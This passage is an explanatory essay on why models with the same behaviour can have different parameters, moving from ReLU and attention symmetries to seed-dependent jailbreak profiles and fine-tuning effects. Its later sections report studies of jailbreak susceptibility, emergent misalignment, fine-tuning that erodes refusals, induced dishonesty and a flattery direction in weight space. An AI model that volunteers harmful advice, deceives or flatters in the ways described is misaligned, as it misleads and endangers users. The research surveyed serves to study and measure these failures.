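One counterexample is enough to refute the uniqueness claim, that systems with the same dispositions have the same parameters, and a network with two units provides it. Each unit multiplies the input by an incoming weight, adds a constant called a bias, and applies the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The network then multiplies each result by an outgoing weight and adds the two products:

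f(x) = 2·ReLU(3x − 1) + 1·ReLU(−x + 2)

At x = 1, the first unit contributes 2 × 2 and the second 1 × 1, so f(1) = 5.

Swapping the units changes the list of parameters from (3, −1, 2, −1, 2, 1) to (−1, 2, 1, 3, −1, 2), but f stays the same because only the order of a sum changes. Replacing the first unit's (3, −1, 2) with (30, −10, 0.2) also leaves f unchanged. At x = 1, for example, the unit now contributes 0.2 × 20, which is still 4. The contribution stays the same for every x because ReLU(10t) = 10·ReLU(t). Any positive factor works in place of 10, so infinitely many parameter settings compute f.

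*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) defines two networks as functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input in a given domain. The versions of f are functionally equivalent on all real numbers, so they share every disposition that concerns only how outputs depend on inputs. The exact uniqueness claim is therefore false. It would still be false if dispositions also depended on internal activity, because swapping two units changes their order in the list but not the activity of either unit.

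The number of equivalent settings grows quickly with network size. A layer of ten units has 10! = 3,628,800 orderings, and a network with two such layers has about 13 trillion. Rescaling adds one continuous degree of freedom per unit. Deng and colleagues count the functions a network with bounded parameters can produce, treating functions as distinct only if they differ by more than a small amount ε. With S parameters and H rescalable units, the count grows like (1/ε)^(S − H), as if each rescalable unit removed one parameter.

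They also prove that, for these networks, reordering and positive rescaling are the only function-preserving rules that are very smooth and apply to every possible parameter setting. Particular settings can allow other changes that preserve the function. If a unit's outgoing weight is 0, for instance, its incoming weight can be anything.

### Symmetries of a transformer

The attention layers of a transformer also have symmetries. An attention head computes a query for one position and a key for another, and their product determines how much the first position draws on the second. If the query is 2 and the key is 3, the product is 6. If the head instead makes every query ten times larger and every key ten times smaller, the product is 20 × 0.3, which is still 6.

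Real queries and keys are lists of numbers, so an invertible matrix can replace the factor of ten as long as the keys undergo the opposite transformation. The same method works for a head's values and the output weights applied to them. Whole heads can also swap places. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) gives these transformations, and *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) finds that head reordering and transformations of the heads' matrices together determine the symmetry of multi-head attention.

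Some designs limit the ways a network's parameters can change without changing its behaviour. Many language models mark word order by rotating queries and keys through an angle that depends on position. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that this restricts which matrices can transform queries and keys, although simple rescaling is still possible and the symmetry between values and outputs is unaffected.

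*Interfaces and Modules* (Kozyra and Bronstein, 2026) presents a program that finds the sets of coordinates in a network that can be reordered independently. GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, has 301 such sets. Twelve are layers of 3,072 units, and the number of ways to order just one of those layers has more than 9,000 digits.

### When a function fixes its parameters

A defender of uniqueness could retreat to a weaker claim, that functionally equivalent networks have the same parameters apart from reordering and rescaling. The two-unit network satisfies it. Its graph consists of three straight pieces:

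| Range of x | f(x) | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | −x + 2 | −1 |
| From 1/3 to 2 | 5x | 5 |
| Above 2 | 6x − 2 | 6 |

Each bend marks where a unit switches on or off. The slope rises by 6 at x = 1/3 and by 1 at x = 2. Because the slope on the far left is −1, the unit that bends at 2 must be the only one active there. Someone who knew only the graph and the architecture could work out where each unit switches, on which side it is active, and that the incoming and outgoing weights of the unit that bends at 1/3 multiply to 6. They couldn't tell whether those weights are 3 and 2 or 30 and 0.2, or which unit comes first in the file.

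*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023) extends this kind of reasoning to networks with many layers. It gives conditions under which a network's function on just part of the input space is enough to fix its parameters, up to reordering and positive rescaling. The proof identifies the weights one layer at a time. The paper also describes an earlier theorem for deep networks that use the smooth function tanh instead of ReLU. Under mild conditions, two such networks with the same function have the same architecture, with parameters that differ only by reordering and changes of sign.

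The conditions rule out real exceptions. For example, if two units have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output, so outgoing weights of 0.5 and 1.5 produce the same output as 1 and 1.

The weaker claim fails when two networks agree only approximately. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a proof that some sequences of networks have outputs that approach 0 everywhere, while the parameters needed to produce those outputs grow without limit. A network whose parameters are all 0 has almost the same outputs as networks late in such a sequence, but its parameters are far from theirs. Separately trained language models never agree exactly, so theorems about exact agreement do little to establish how close their parameters must be.

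### Equal now, unequal after a change

Networks that compute the same function can behave differently after the same change to their parameters. Suppose every parameter in both versions of the two-unit network is rounded to a whole number. The first version's parameters are already whole numbers, so it still outputs 5 at x = 1. In the rescaled version, the outgoing weight of 0.2 rounds to 0, which removes the first unit's contribution and reduces the output to 1.

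The two versions also respond differently to retraining. Suppose a developer wants f(1) to be 4 and takes one step of gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the error. Using half the squared error and a step size of 0.01, the first version's outgoing weight goes from 2 to 1.98. In the rescaled version, this weight has ten times as much effect on the output, so it goes from 0.2 to 0.

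| First unit | f(1) | f(1) after rounding | f(1) after one training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1, 2) | 5 | 5 | 4.85 |
| (30, −10, 0.2) | 5 | 1 | 0.97 |

The first version moves slightly towards the target of 4, while the second overshoots it by a lot. *Same Function, Different Gradients* shows the same effect in attention, where rescaling a head's queries and keys leaves the model's outputs unchanged but makes the gradients larger for one set of weights and smaller for the other.

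The two versions have the same dispositions to respond to inputs, which are what people usually mean when they call a model honest or harmful. They differ in their dispositions to respond to rounding or retraining, which one could call dispositions to acquire other dispositions. If these also count as behavioural dispositions, rescaling is no longer a counterexample to uniqueness. Swapping units still is, because rounding and gradient descent apply the same rule to every unit, so either process gives the same result for the swapped network as for the original, except that the units are swapped.

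The difference matters to anyone who tests a model and then compresses or fine-tunes it. The two versions of f give identical outputs, so no amount of testing them could show which one would behave the same after rounding. An investigator would have to look at the parameters, or round a copy and test that.

Two sets of parameters that are equivalent in exact arithmetic may no longer be equivalent once a computer rounds them for storage. In *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes*, Koike-Akino (2026) searched for equivalent versions of language models whose files compress better. He rescaled units by powers of two, because ordinary floating-point formats can usually store the results without rounding, and checked the outputs again after storage. For SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million parameters, the strictest search saved 14,416 bytes out of about 208 million and produced no output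 error on the samples he checked.

### Two ways to draw a skull

Rescaling is an artificial way to make equivalent networks. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that reached the same behaviour by different histories. Each network takes the position of a pixel as input and gives the pixel's colour as output, so a picture shows everything the network does. One network draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers converted it to a standard layered form. They then gave a second network the same architecture with random weights and trained it by gradient descent to copy the picture, and the two skulls look the same.

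The networks are very different internally. The evolved network represents the skull's left–right symmetry in its early layers and reuses the same information for both halves. Separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network shows no symmetry until its last layer and builds the picture from a disorderly patchwork. When the researchers varied single weights of the evolved network, the mouth opened or one eye winked, but the image was still a skull. Doing the same to the trained network produced meaningless distortions.

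Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation "fractured" because the network stores one idea in several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" because things that should be independent affect one another. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such pairs of networks as equivalent under observation but not under intervention.

The disorder remained when the researchers analysed the main directions of variation in the trained network's activations and when they moved many weights at once. This addresses the objection that the network might look orderly if one examined combinations of units instead of single units. A more serious limitation is that the evidence comes from a few small networks that each draw one image. Picbreeder's users also changed both the architecture and the weights over many generations, so the comparison doesn't isolate which part of that history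 produced the order.

For language models, the evidence is only suggestive. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three trials out of three, but got the total wrong every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. The model could have had separate mechanisms for adding different things, or one unreliable mechanism that certain words disturbed.

### Equal on all inputs, on a test, or in a trait

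When people say that two models "behave the same", they often mean something much weaker than functional equivalence. They may mean that the models gave the same answers on a test set, or only that they share a broad trait, such as rarely lying. More parameter settings produce the same behaviour under each weaker definition.

A network with a single unit, g(x) = 5·ReLU(x), agrees with f at every point from 1/3 to 2. Testing both networks at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 would show no difference. But f(0) = 2 while g(0) = 0, and f(3) = 16 while g(3) = 15. Agreement on tested inputs supports conclusions about other inputs only if there is some reason to think the similarity extends beyond the test.

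Two models can share a trait without having the same parameters, or even behaving the same way in every situation. As in the earlier example, two models can lie at the same overall rate but respond very differently to pressure. Training runs that differ only in their seed can also produce models with similar average scores but different safety behaviour.

Koike-Akino had far more freedom to change the parameters when the model's behaviour had to stay only approximately the same, rather than exactly the same. One altered version of SmolLM2-135M had a compressed file about 6% smaller than the original's. On 8,192 tokens of text not used in the search, the two versions had the same most probable next token 97.3% of the time. Their accuracy on a test of physical common sense was 68.7% and 68.1%. By most standards the two versions behave the same, though their predictions are not identical.

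Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, show how much models can differ despite such similarity. They trained 278 small transformers, which differed only in their random seed, on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models were not given the cities' coordinates. Their final pretraining errors were all within 5% of one another.

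The researchers then fine-tuned every model to calculate the angle between two lines, each connecting a pair of cities. The training examples used four cities from the Americas or four from the rest of the world, and the test mixed the two groups. Test accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Pretraining error predicted little of this variation, and most models that failed the test had learned the training task well.

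To find the cause, Yang and Park tried two ways of training two poor models to imitate a good one. Imitating its next-token probabilities raised their agreement with it on the most probable token from 81% to 83–84%, but their accuracy after fine-tuning stayed at about 7%. Imitating its internal activations raised that accuracy to 27–28%. This is good evidence that how a model represents the cities affects what it can learn next. It is weaker evidence that models with *identical* behaviour would differ as much, because the models trained on next-token probabilities still disagreed with the good one on 16–17% of tokens, and those differences could matter.

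### The clock and the pizza

Two networks might also do the same task by different procedures. The best-known example is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59. The networks learned to place the numbers around circles, and the researchers concluded that the networks used these circles in two different ways.

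In the Clock procedure, a network represents each number as an angle and adds the angles. On a clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. Their sum is 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. Because the network stores each angle as the coordinates of a point on a circle, it has to multiply the coordinates of the two points to add their angles.

In the Pizza procedure, the network averages the two points. The average of 1 and 3 lies towards 2 o'clock, and the average of 8 and 8 lies at 8 o'clock, directly opposite. Both pairs add up to 4 on a clock, and every other pair with that sum also has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8. The network can therefore get the answer by finding the line, which requires only an absolute value, an operation that is easy to build from ReLU units. The procedure fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such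 as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their midpoints are all at the centre. The networks compensate by using several circles on which the numbers are spaced differently.

A Pizza network should be more confident when its two inputs are close together on the circle, whereas a Clock network's confidence should not depend on the distance. Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza pattern in a network with fixed attention and the Clock pattern in a network with ordinary attention. When they restricted the fixed-attention network to a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%.

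Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the conclusion. They took Zhong and colleagues' published networks and analysed all the units that work with the same circle together, rather than one by one. In both networks the activity of such a group formed a flat disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. Averaging two points produces this shape, so the "Clock" network seems to use the Pizza procedure too. It also responded most strongly when its two inputs were close together, which was supposed to distinguish the Pizza procedure. A third design, which kept the two inputs separate at first, produced a different shape.

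*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from several of its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3 and remainder 2 when divided by 4 is 10. Similarly, each group of units favours a set of evenly spaced answers, and the correct answer is the one that all the groups favour.

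Given the later work, the Clock and the Pizza are a poor example of networks with nothing in common. The uniqueness claim still fails, because the networks have different parameters whatever one calls their procedure. According to the later work, they also differ in their low-level details, so whether they use "the same algorithm" depends partly on how detailed the description of an algorithm is.

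### Many circuits in one network

Even a single network may have more than one correct description. Researchers often explain a behaviour by finding a circuit, a small part of the network that can produce the behaviour by itself. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It was small enough for them to check every candidate circuit.

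Méloux and colleagues found many circuits that perfectly reproduced a network's XOR behaviour, and several consistent interpretations of any given circuit. They also started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. One natural algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is true but not both, while another checks separately for "only the first" and "only the second". The researchers tested two candidate algorithms and found perfect matches for both, each in several places. They used a demanding standard for a match, which required that changing an intermediate step of the algorithm have the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding activity in the network.

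In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in language models. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy repeated sequences, for example by continuing with D after seeing A B C D and later A B C. Some circuits came from runs with common tokens and others from runs with rare ones. The circuits contained different connections, which could suggest that the models copy common and rare tokens by different mechanisms.

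Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the method used to search for circuits picks one of many interchangeable circuits. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common tokens, and vice versa. Extracting a circuit again under the same conditions gave a different set of connections. In all the models except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained six small transformers that used different components for two rules, and the tests detected the difference. The tests could still have missed very small effects, or differences at a finer level than whole components.

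If two searches of the same network can return different circuits, finding different circuits in two networks is not enough to show that the networks work differently. To show that, researchers need to test what each circuit does when they change or transfer its parts, which takes a lot of computation in large models.

### How different equivalent models can be

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove a limit on how networks with the same behaviour can differ. It concerns the last step of the calculation, which turns final activations into scores. Suppose that two models have the same number d of final activations and give every entry the same score for every input. Suppose also that each model's weights for this step include d linearly independent rows, and that one model's final activations vary in all d dimensions across all inputs. Then a single invertible matrix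 turns one model's final activations into the other's.

In the toy customer-service network, the activations (1.0, 0.5) and the row (2.0, 1.0) gave a score of 2.5. Suppose a second network replaces the first activation with the sum of the two, giving (1.5, 0.5). With the row (2.0, −1.0), its score is 3.0 − 0.5, or 2.5 again. Adjusting the other rows in the same way makes the two networks equivalent, and subtracting the second activation from the first recovers the original first activation.

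The proof uses the fact that d independent equations determine d unknowns. Only one set of final activations can produce a given set of scores for d independent rows. Both models have the same scores, so each model's activations determine the other's, and the relation between them is linear because all the equations are linear. If the last step also includes biases, the relation can add a constant shift, which makes it affine.

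The theorem doesn't apply to the two-unit network or the skull networks because they don't meet its conditions. The two-unit network has one output, which cannot determine two activations, and a skull network has only three outputs. A language model has tens of thousands of outputs and usually only a few thousand final activations, so its outputs reveal much more about its last layer.

Lee and Kondor show that if two models approximately agree, their final activations approximately match too. If the scores differ by ε (root mean square over inputs), the activations differ by at most ε/σ after the best matching, where σ measures how strongly the second model's scores respond to its least influential direction. With ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.2 when σ = 0.5, but 10 when σ = 0.01, which may be too large to be a real restriction.

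The theorem covers only the last layer, so it doesn't settle how far the earlier layers of equivalent models can differ. In practice, it may mean that a tool made for one model works on another. Lee and Kondor trained simple classifiers to detect features such as toxicity and jailbreak attempts in the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B, then transferred them to Mistral-7B, from a different company, without labelled examples from the second model. The transferred classifiers scored from 0.67 for jailbreak attempts to 0.97 for sentiment, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two models are far from equivalent, so the result doesn't test the theorem directly, but it suggests that separately trained models share some structure.

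### Multiple realisation

Philosophers call it multiple realisation when different underlying structures produce the same property or behaviour. In 1967 Hilary Putnam used the idea against the theory that pain is a particular type of brain state. He argued that a mammal, a reptile and an octopus can presumably all be in pain, although their brains are very different. Jerry Fodor extended the argument to other sciences in 1974. People can pay with shells, banknotes or cheques, so a law of economics about payments need not correspond to any single law of physics.

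Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro object in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016) that many alleged cases of multiple realization are trivial. Two things that do the same job always differ in some way, but they count as a case only if the difference affects how they do it. In Shapiro's favourite example, a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design remove corks in the same way, whereas a waiter's corkscrew with one lever and a winged one with two are different mechanisms.

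By this standard, reordering a network's units makes only a trivial difference, like changing the colour of a corkscrew. Rescaling is also trivial when explaining why f(1) is 5, since the same two units bend at the same two points, but it matters when explaining what happens after rounding. Whether a difference counts can therefore depend on the disposition being explained. The skull networks are a stronger case, because one draws both halves of the face from shared information and the other doesn't. The Clock and the Pizza would have been another strong case, but the later studies make that doubtful.

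A well-studied biological example is the pyloric circuit, a small group of neurons in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters that produces a three-phase rhythm. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* models the circuit as three cells connected by seven inhibitory synapses. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model, varying the strengths of the synapses and the electrical properties of the cells. Many versions with very different parameters produced almost the same rhythm.

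Later work confirms that vastly different parameters can produce similar activity. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* treats this as established for this circuit. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, simulated circuits all fired in the same order with similar timing, but seven of their 15 parameters each varied across more than 94% of the allowed range. One reason, according to *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, is that a circuit has many more parameters than its rhythm has features, so many combinations must give the same result.

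Someone persuaded by Polger and Shapiro could reply that all these circuits have the same cells and connections, differ only in the connections' strengths, and so work in one way. That is reasonable for a healthy crab in ordinary water. But *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports that many of the important parameters vary two- to sixfold between real animals. Marder and her colleagues exposed the circuits to changes in temperature, acidity and potassium. The rhythm withstood large changes in every animal, but it broke down under extreme ones, in ways that revealed differences between animals that did not show in their normal rhythms.

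## How the training run and later fine-tuning shape dispositions

Marder's crabs had similar rhythms until extreme conditions exposed their differences. Language models trained with the same recipe can also look alike until someone tests them with jailbreaks, which are prompts that present a harmful request in a way a model is less likely to refuse. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) asked whether models with the same architecture, pretraining data and safety training fail on the same jailbreaks. If they did, an investigator could learn these dispositions from the recipe without examining the parameters that a particular training run produced.

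### One recipe, several runs

Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection of models that includes 1-billion-parameter models for 25 data recipes. A data recipe is a body of text plus the choices about how to filter it, remove duplicates and mix sources. For each recipe, DataDecide has three pretraining runs with different seeds. The researchers gave each of these 75 base models the same safety post-training twice, with two seeds that changed only the order of the examples, producing 150 models. They sampled 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and an automatic judge labelled each answer as a refusal or not.

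Every model thus has a profile, which lists its non-refusal rate for each prompt. Two models that both fail 50% of the time can have profiles with a correlation of −1, if each always fails on the prompts that the other always refuses. Chang and colleagues corrected the correlations for the noise that comes from having only 20 answers per prompt:

| What the two models share | Average correlation |
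|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Data recipe, but not pretraining run | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run on the same data lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes.

Even models that share neither a run nor a recipe agree considerably on which prompts they refuse, because some requests are easy for any model to refuse and some jailbreaks work on almost all models. In one part of the test, each prompt combined one of 300 requests with one of 91 reusable templates, so the researchers could estimate and subtract the effect of each request and each template. The gap in agreement between models from the same run and models from different runs of the same recipe then grew from 0.210 to 0.525. The runs differ mainly in which combinations of request and template succeed as jailbreaks.

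The gap also appeared in models with 150 and 300 million parameters and with a different set of safety data. The automatic judge is a weakness in the evidence because it missed many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 53%, which an audit reduced to 28%. Two of the researchers also labelled 1,200 answers themselves. The gap on those answers was 0.156 by their labels and 0.203 by the judge's, so the judge's mistakes don't account for all of it. It is unknown whether the gap appears in much larger models.

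The data recipe matters more for *how often* a model fails. It accounted for 49% of the variance in average failure rates, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the post-training seed. These shares are imprecise (the 95% interval for the recipe is 12% to 70%), but the pretraining run clearly matters here too. Comparing two recipes using one model from each gave the wrong order 23% of the time, judged against the average of all six models per recipe.

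For someone testing a single model, the profiles matter more than the averages. Two models from the same pretraining run shared the same most effective template in 67% of pairs, compared with only 27% for models from different runs of the same recipe. The profiles were distinctive enough to match all 75 pretraining runs correctly across the two post-training seeds. Fifty randomly chosen prompts were enough to do this 98% of the time.

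### Repeating a run with the same seed

Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the base models twice more with its original seed, code and data, starting from parameters that were identical to the last bit. After post-training, models from different runs with this seed had an average correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for models from different seeds of the same recipe and 0.985 for models from a single run. Repeating the seed therefore recovered only a small part of the similarity found between models from a single run.

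Two further models were each trained with the starting parameters of one base model and the data order of another. The correlation was 0.822 for pairs that shared only the starting parameters, 0.822 for pairs that shared only the data order, and 0.823 for pairs that shared neither.

The likely cause is the rounding that made identical requests about Richard Feynman produce different answers. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so a difference in a late decimal place can grow over many thousands of steps into a different set of parameters. The two reruns used the same kind of hardware, but their models had a correlation of only 0.851. All of these reruns copied or mixed just a few base models, so the exact figures might differ for others.

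These results are consistent with the determination claim, since the runs ended with different parameters, but they count against the idea that architecture, data and seed fix a model's dispositions. A defender could restore that idea by including every rounding error in the description of the training run, just as premise 1 had to include the batch in the way of running. But nobody records those errors during pretraining, whereas anyone can copy the finished parameters.

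D'Amour and colleagues popularised the term "underspecification" for training procedures that can return many different models with equally good test scores. In work that Chang and colleagues cite, models that differed only in their random seed had nearly the same accuracy but made different individual predictions and scored differently on measures of bias.

### Randomness after pretraining

Post-training seeds had little effect on which jailbreaks worked, but fine-tuning seeds can noticeably change how often a model complies with harmful requests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general-purpose sets of about 14,600 questions and answers, with no safety-related questions. They repeated each fine-tuning with five seeds and tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe requests.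 Fine-tuning on this harmless data made both models comply with many more of the requests.

The size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, one Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests and another, trained with a different seed, fulfilled 82%. Part of this gap is chance, since the models sampled their answers. But if all five models shared the same true rate, sampling alone would typically have spread their scores by less than five percentage points.

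Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the same questions. These models were far less harmful than the ones fine-tuned on human answers. The loss of safety therefore seems to come mostly from the new content or its style rather than from fine-tuning itself.

Chance has more influence in reinforcement learning, because the model's sampled answers become its training data. A toy project by Zhong (2026), *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, is an extreme example. Zhong trained the small model Qwen3.5-2B 60 times on the same 2,400 prompts in the same order, and after each answer asked the model what reward from 0 to 9 it wanted. This question had two wordings, each used in 30 runs.

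The resulting models differed widely. Some claimed human-like feelings, one sounded like a party loyalist, and another produced hyphenated nonsense. The original model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, but the trained ones identified themselves as anything from Llama-3 to "the Guardian Angel of China". These differences could arise by accident if a model rated an odd answer highly early in a run, because training would then make similar answers more common. Many of the models also said yes to almost any question, so their claims to have feelings are weak evidence that they have them. Commercial developers use less arbitrary rewards, which should make the models from separate runs more alike. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common.

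### Emergent misalignment

Similar training can produce different dispositions by chance, but training can also change dispositions in a consistent direction that its designers did not intend. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, discussed earlier as evidence for the persona selection model. In the original experiments, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code without mentioning the flaws. Before this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to eight selected questions unrelated to the tasks. Afterwards, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time.

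Two controls narrow down the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not arise when the training code was secure, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to produce it. It also did not arise when the code was insecure but the user had asked for it for educational purposes, so the flawed code alone doesn't explain the effect. What the code implies about the assistant who writes it seems to matter, which fits the persona explanation.

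*Re-Emergent Misalignment* defends a rival explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. Erosion fits the results of Fraser and colleagues well, since harmless data made their models comply with more unsafe requests. It fits the educational control less well, because nearly the same code should cause nearly the same erosion. The two explanations may also cover different behaviour. Losing its refusals would explain why a model helps a user who asks for something harmful, but a model that volunteers harmful advice in reply to an innocent question seems to have acquired a new disposition as well.

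The change in parameters can be very small. In low-rank adaptation, as Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set it out, a weight matrix W₀ becomes

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

where α sets the size of the change, B has r columns and A has r rows. The number r is the adapter's rank. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, W₀ has about 16.8 million entries, while an adapter of rank 1 has only 8,192. Turner and colleagues showed in 2025 that a single rank-1 adapter can produce emergent misalignment. Such an adapter measures the layer's input along one direction and adds a multiple of one other direction to the output, which is close to what researchers do when they steer a model with a persona vector.

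Fine-tuning a model on incorrect answers can also make it less honest outside the subject it was trained on. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on correct or incorrect answers about mathematics, medicine and code, and tested it with parts of the honesty benchmark MASK. On one part, the honesty score was 56.9 after training on correct mathematics answers and 34.3 after training on incorrect ones. For medicine, the scores were 55.1 and 38.0.

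Training on bad data did not always make models less honest. Training on incorrect mathematics didn't lower honesty on the disinformation part of the MASK benchmark. On another benchmark, the model trained on severely insecure code deceived in 26.8% of cases, almost the same as the original model's 26.9%. The amount of bad data needed to lower honesty also varied. Adding 1% of incorrect medical answers to an ordinary training set made Qwen2.5-7B about 25% less honest than the original model, but Llama only about 8% less.

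### Can more training undo it?

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, first misaligned three sizes of GPT-4.1 and then fine-tuned them again on correct versions of the same material. They used either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or the 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code. For each test question they kept only the most harmful of ten answers, so the scores, from 0 to 1, describe how bad a model can get and not how bad it usually is:

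| Training data | Original | After bad data | After corrected data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Code | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.24 |

The corrected data undid only part of the damage on average, so fine-tuning on the right answers evidently doesn't restore the original parameters. The largest model recovered best, with its harmfulness on trivia falling from 0.80 to 0.18, while the smallest model trained on code was no less harmful afterwards (0.21 before and 0.23 after). The models' stated intentions recovered more completely. After corrected trivia, they chose harmful options in hypothetical scenarios only 9% of the time, down from 92%, though their answers to other questions could still be quite harmful.

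Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, tested whether narrow good examples can make a model broadly better, just as narrow bad examples can make one broadly worse. They took a version of Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions but not trained for safety, and fine-tuned it on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe answers from a single category, such as harassment. The model became safer across a broad benchmark, including in a category whose examples the researchers had removed from the training data.

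The researchers wrote the safe answers in four versions, each based on a different set of principles, including consequentialism (which judges acts by their results) and duty-based ethics. Even after narrow training on consequentialist answers, a model agreed more with consequentialist statements than with duty-based ones. Simply learning to refuse anything that sounds harmful would not produce that pattern, though it could account for much of the gain in safety.

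OpenAI reported a related effect when it used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, which improved on kinds of scenario it had not been trained on and on separate alignment tests. The effect was much weaker in other models they tried. They suspect that their training data were not good enough for those models, and that newer models have less room to improve.

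### Harmless data that misleads

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, produced bad behaviour from data in which every answer was appropriate, whereas in emergent misalignment someone reading the training data could notice that the answers were bad. One of their training sets had 1,000 examples about matters such as animal breeding, where choosing by sex is normal. Training four models on these examples raised the share of misaligned answers to questions about gender equality, for example in the workplace, from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. Examples that encouraged researchers to keep and share data similarly led to bad advice about the private data of app users.

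Unlike emergent misalignment, this effect is narrow. At most 2% of the fine-tuned models' answers to the original emergent-misalignment questions were misaligned, so a general safety test would probably miss the problem. In the privacy case, adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably reduce the effect, but adding examples about the affected subject did. Rewording the test questions weakened the effect without removing it, so shared vocabulary is probably only part of the cause. According to Bakman and colleagues, the models already represented the two kinds of question similarly before fine-tuning, which then shifted both in the same direction.

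The effect of a training example depends on the model being trained. Two subjects that seem unrelated to a person may be close together in a model's activations, and training on one then changes the model's answers about the other.

### Traits as directions in weight space

Instead of describing a trait by the data that produced it, one can describe it by the change in parameters. If θ₀ are the parameters before fine-tuning and θ₁ the parameters afterwards, the difference is

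δ = θ₁ − θ₀

The change that fine-tuning makes to a model's parameters, δ, is a direction in weight space, which has one dimension for each parameter. A researcher can add a multiple λ of this change to the original parameters θ₀, giving θ₀ + λδ. In 2022 Ilharco and colleagues made a language model's text less toxic by training a copy on toxic text and then subtracting the resulting change from the original. In 2025 Sun and colleagues made "personality vectors" from changes of this kind and found that they could scale and combine them.

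Take the earlier example of a model that either gives an honest opinion or flatters. With activations of (1.0, 0.5), the honest opinion had a score of 1.5. The row of weights for flattery was (1.0, 0), which gave a score of 1.0. Suppose fine-tuning changes this row to (1.6, 0.2) and leaves everything else alone. Then δ is (0.6, 0.2) in that row and zero elsewhere, and each multiple of it adds 0.7 to the score for flattery:

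| λ | Score for flattery | Probability of the honest opinion at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.3 | 77% |
| 0 | 1.0 | 62% |
| 1 | 1.7 | 45% |
| 2 | 2.4 | 29% |

A real δ affects many layers, so its effects add up this neatly only for small changes. Unlike steering, the method changes θ itself, so any copy of the changed parameters also has the trait.

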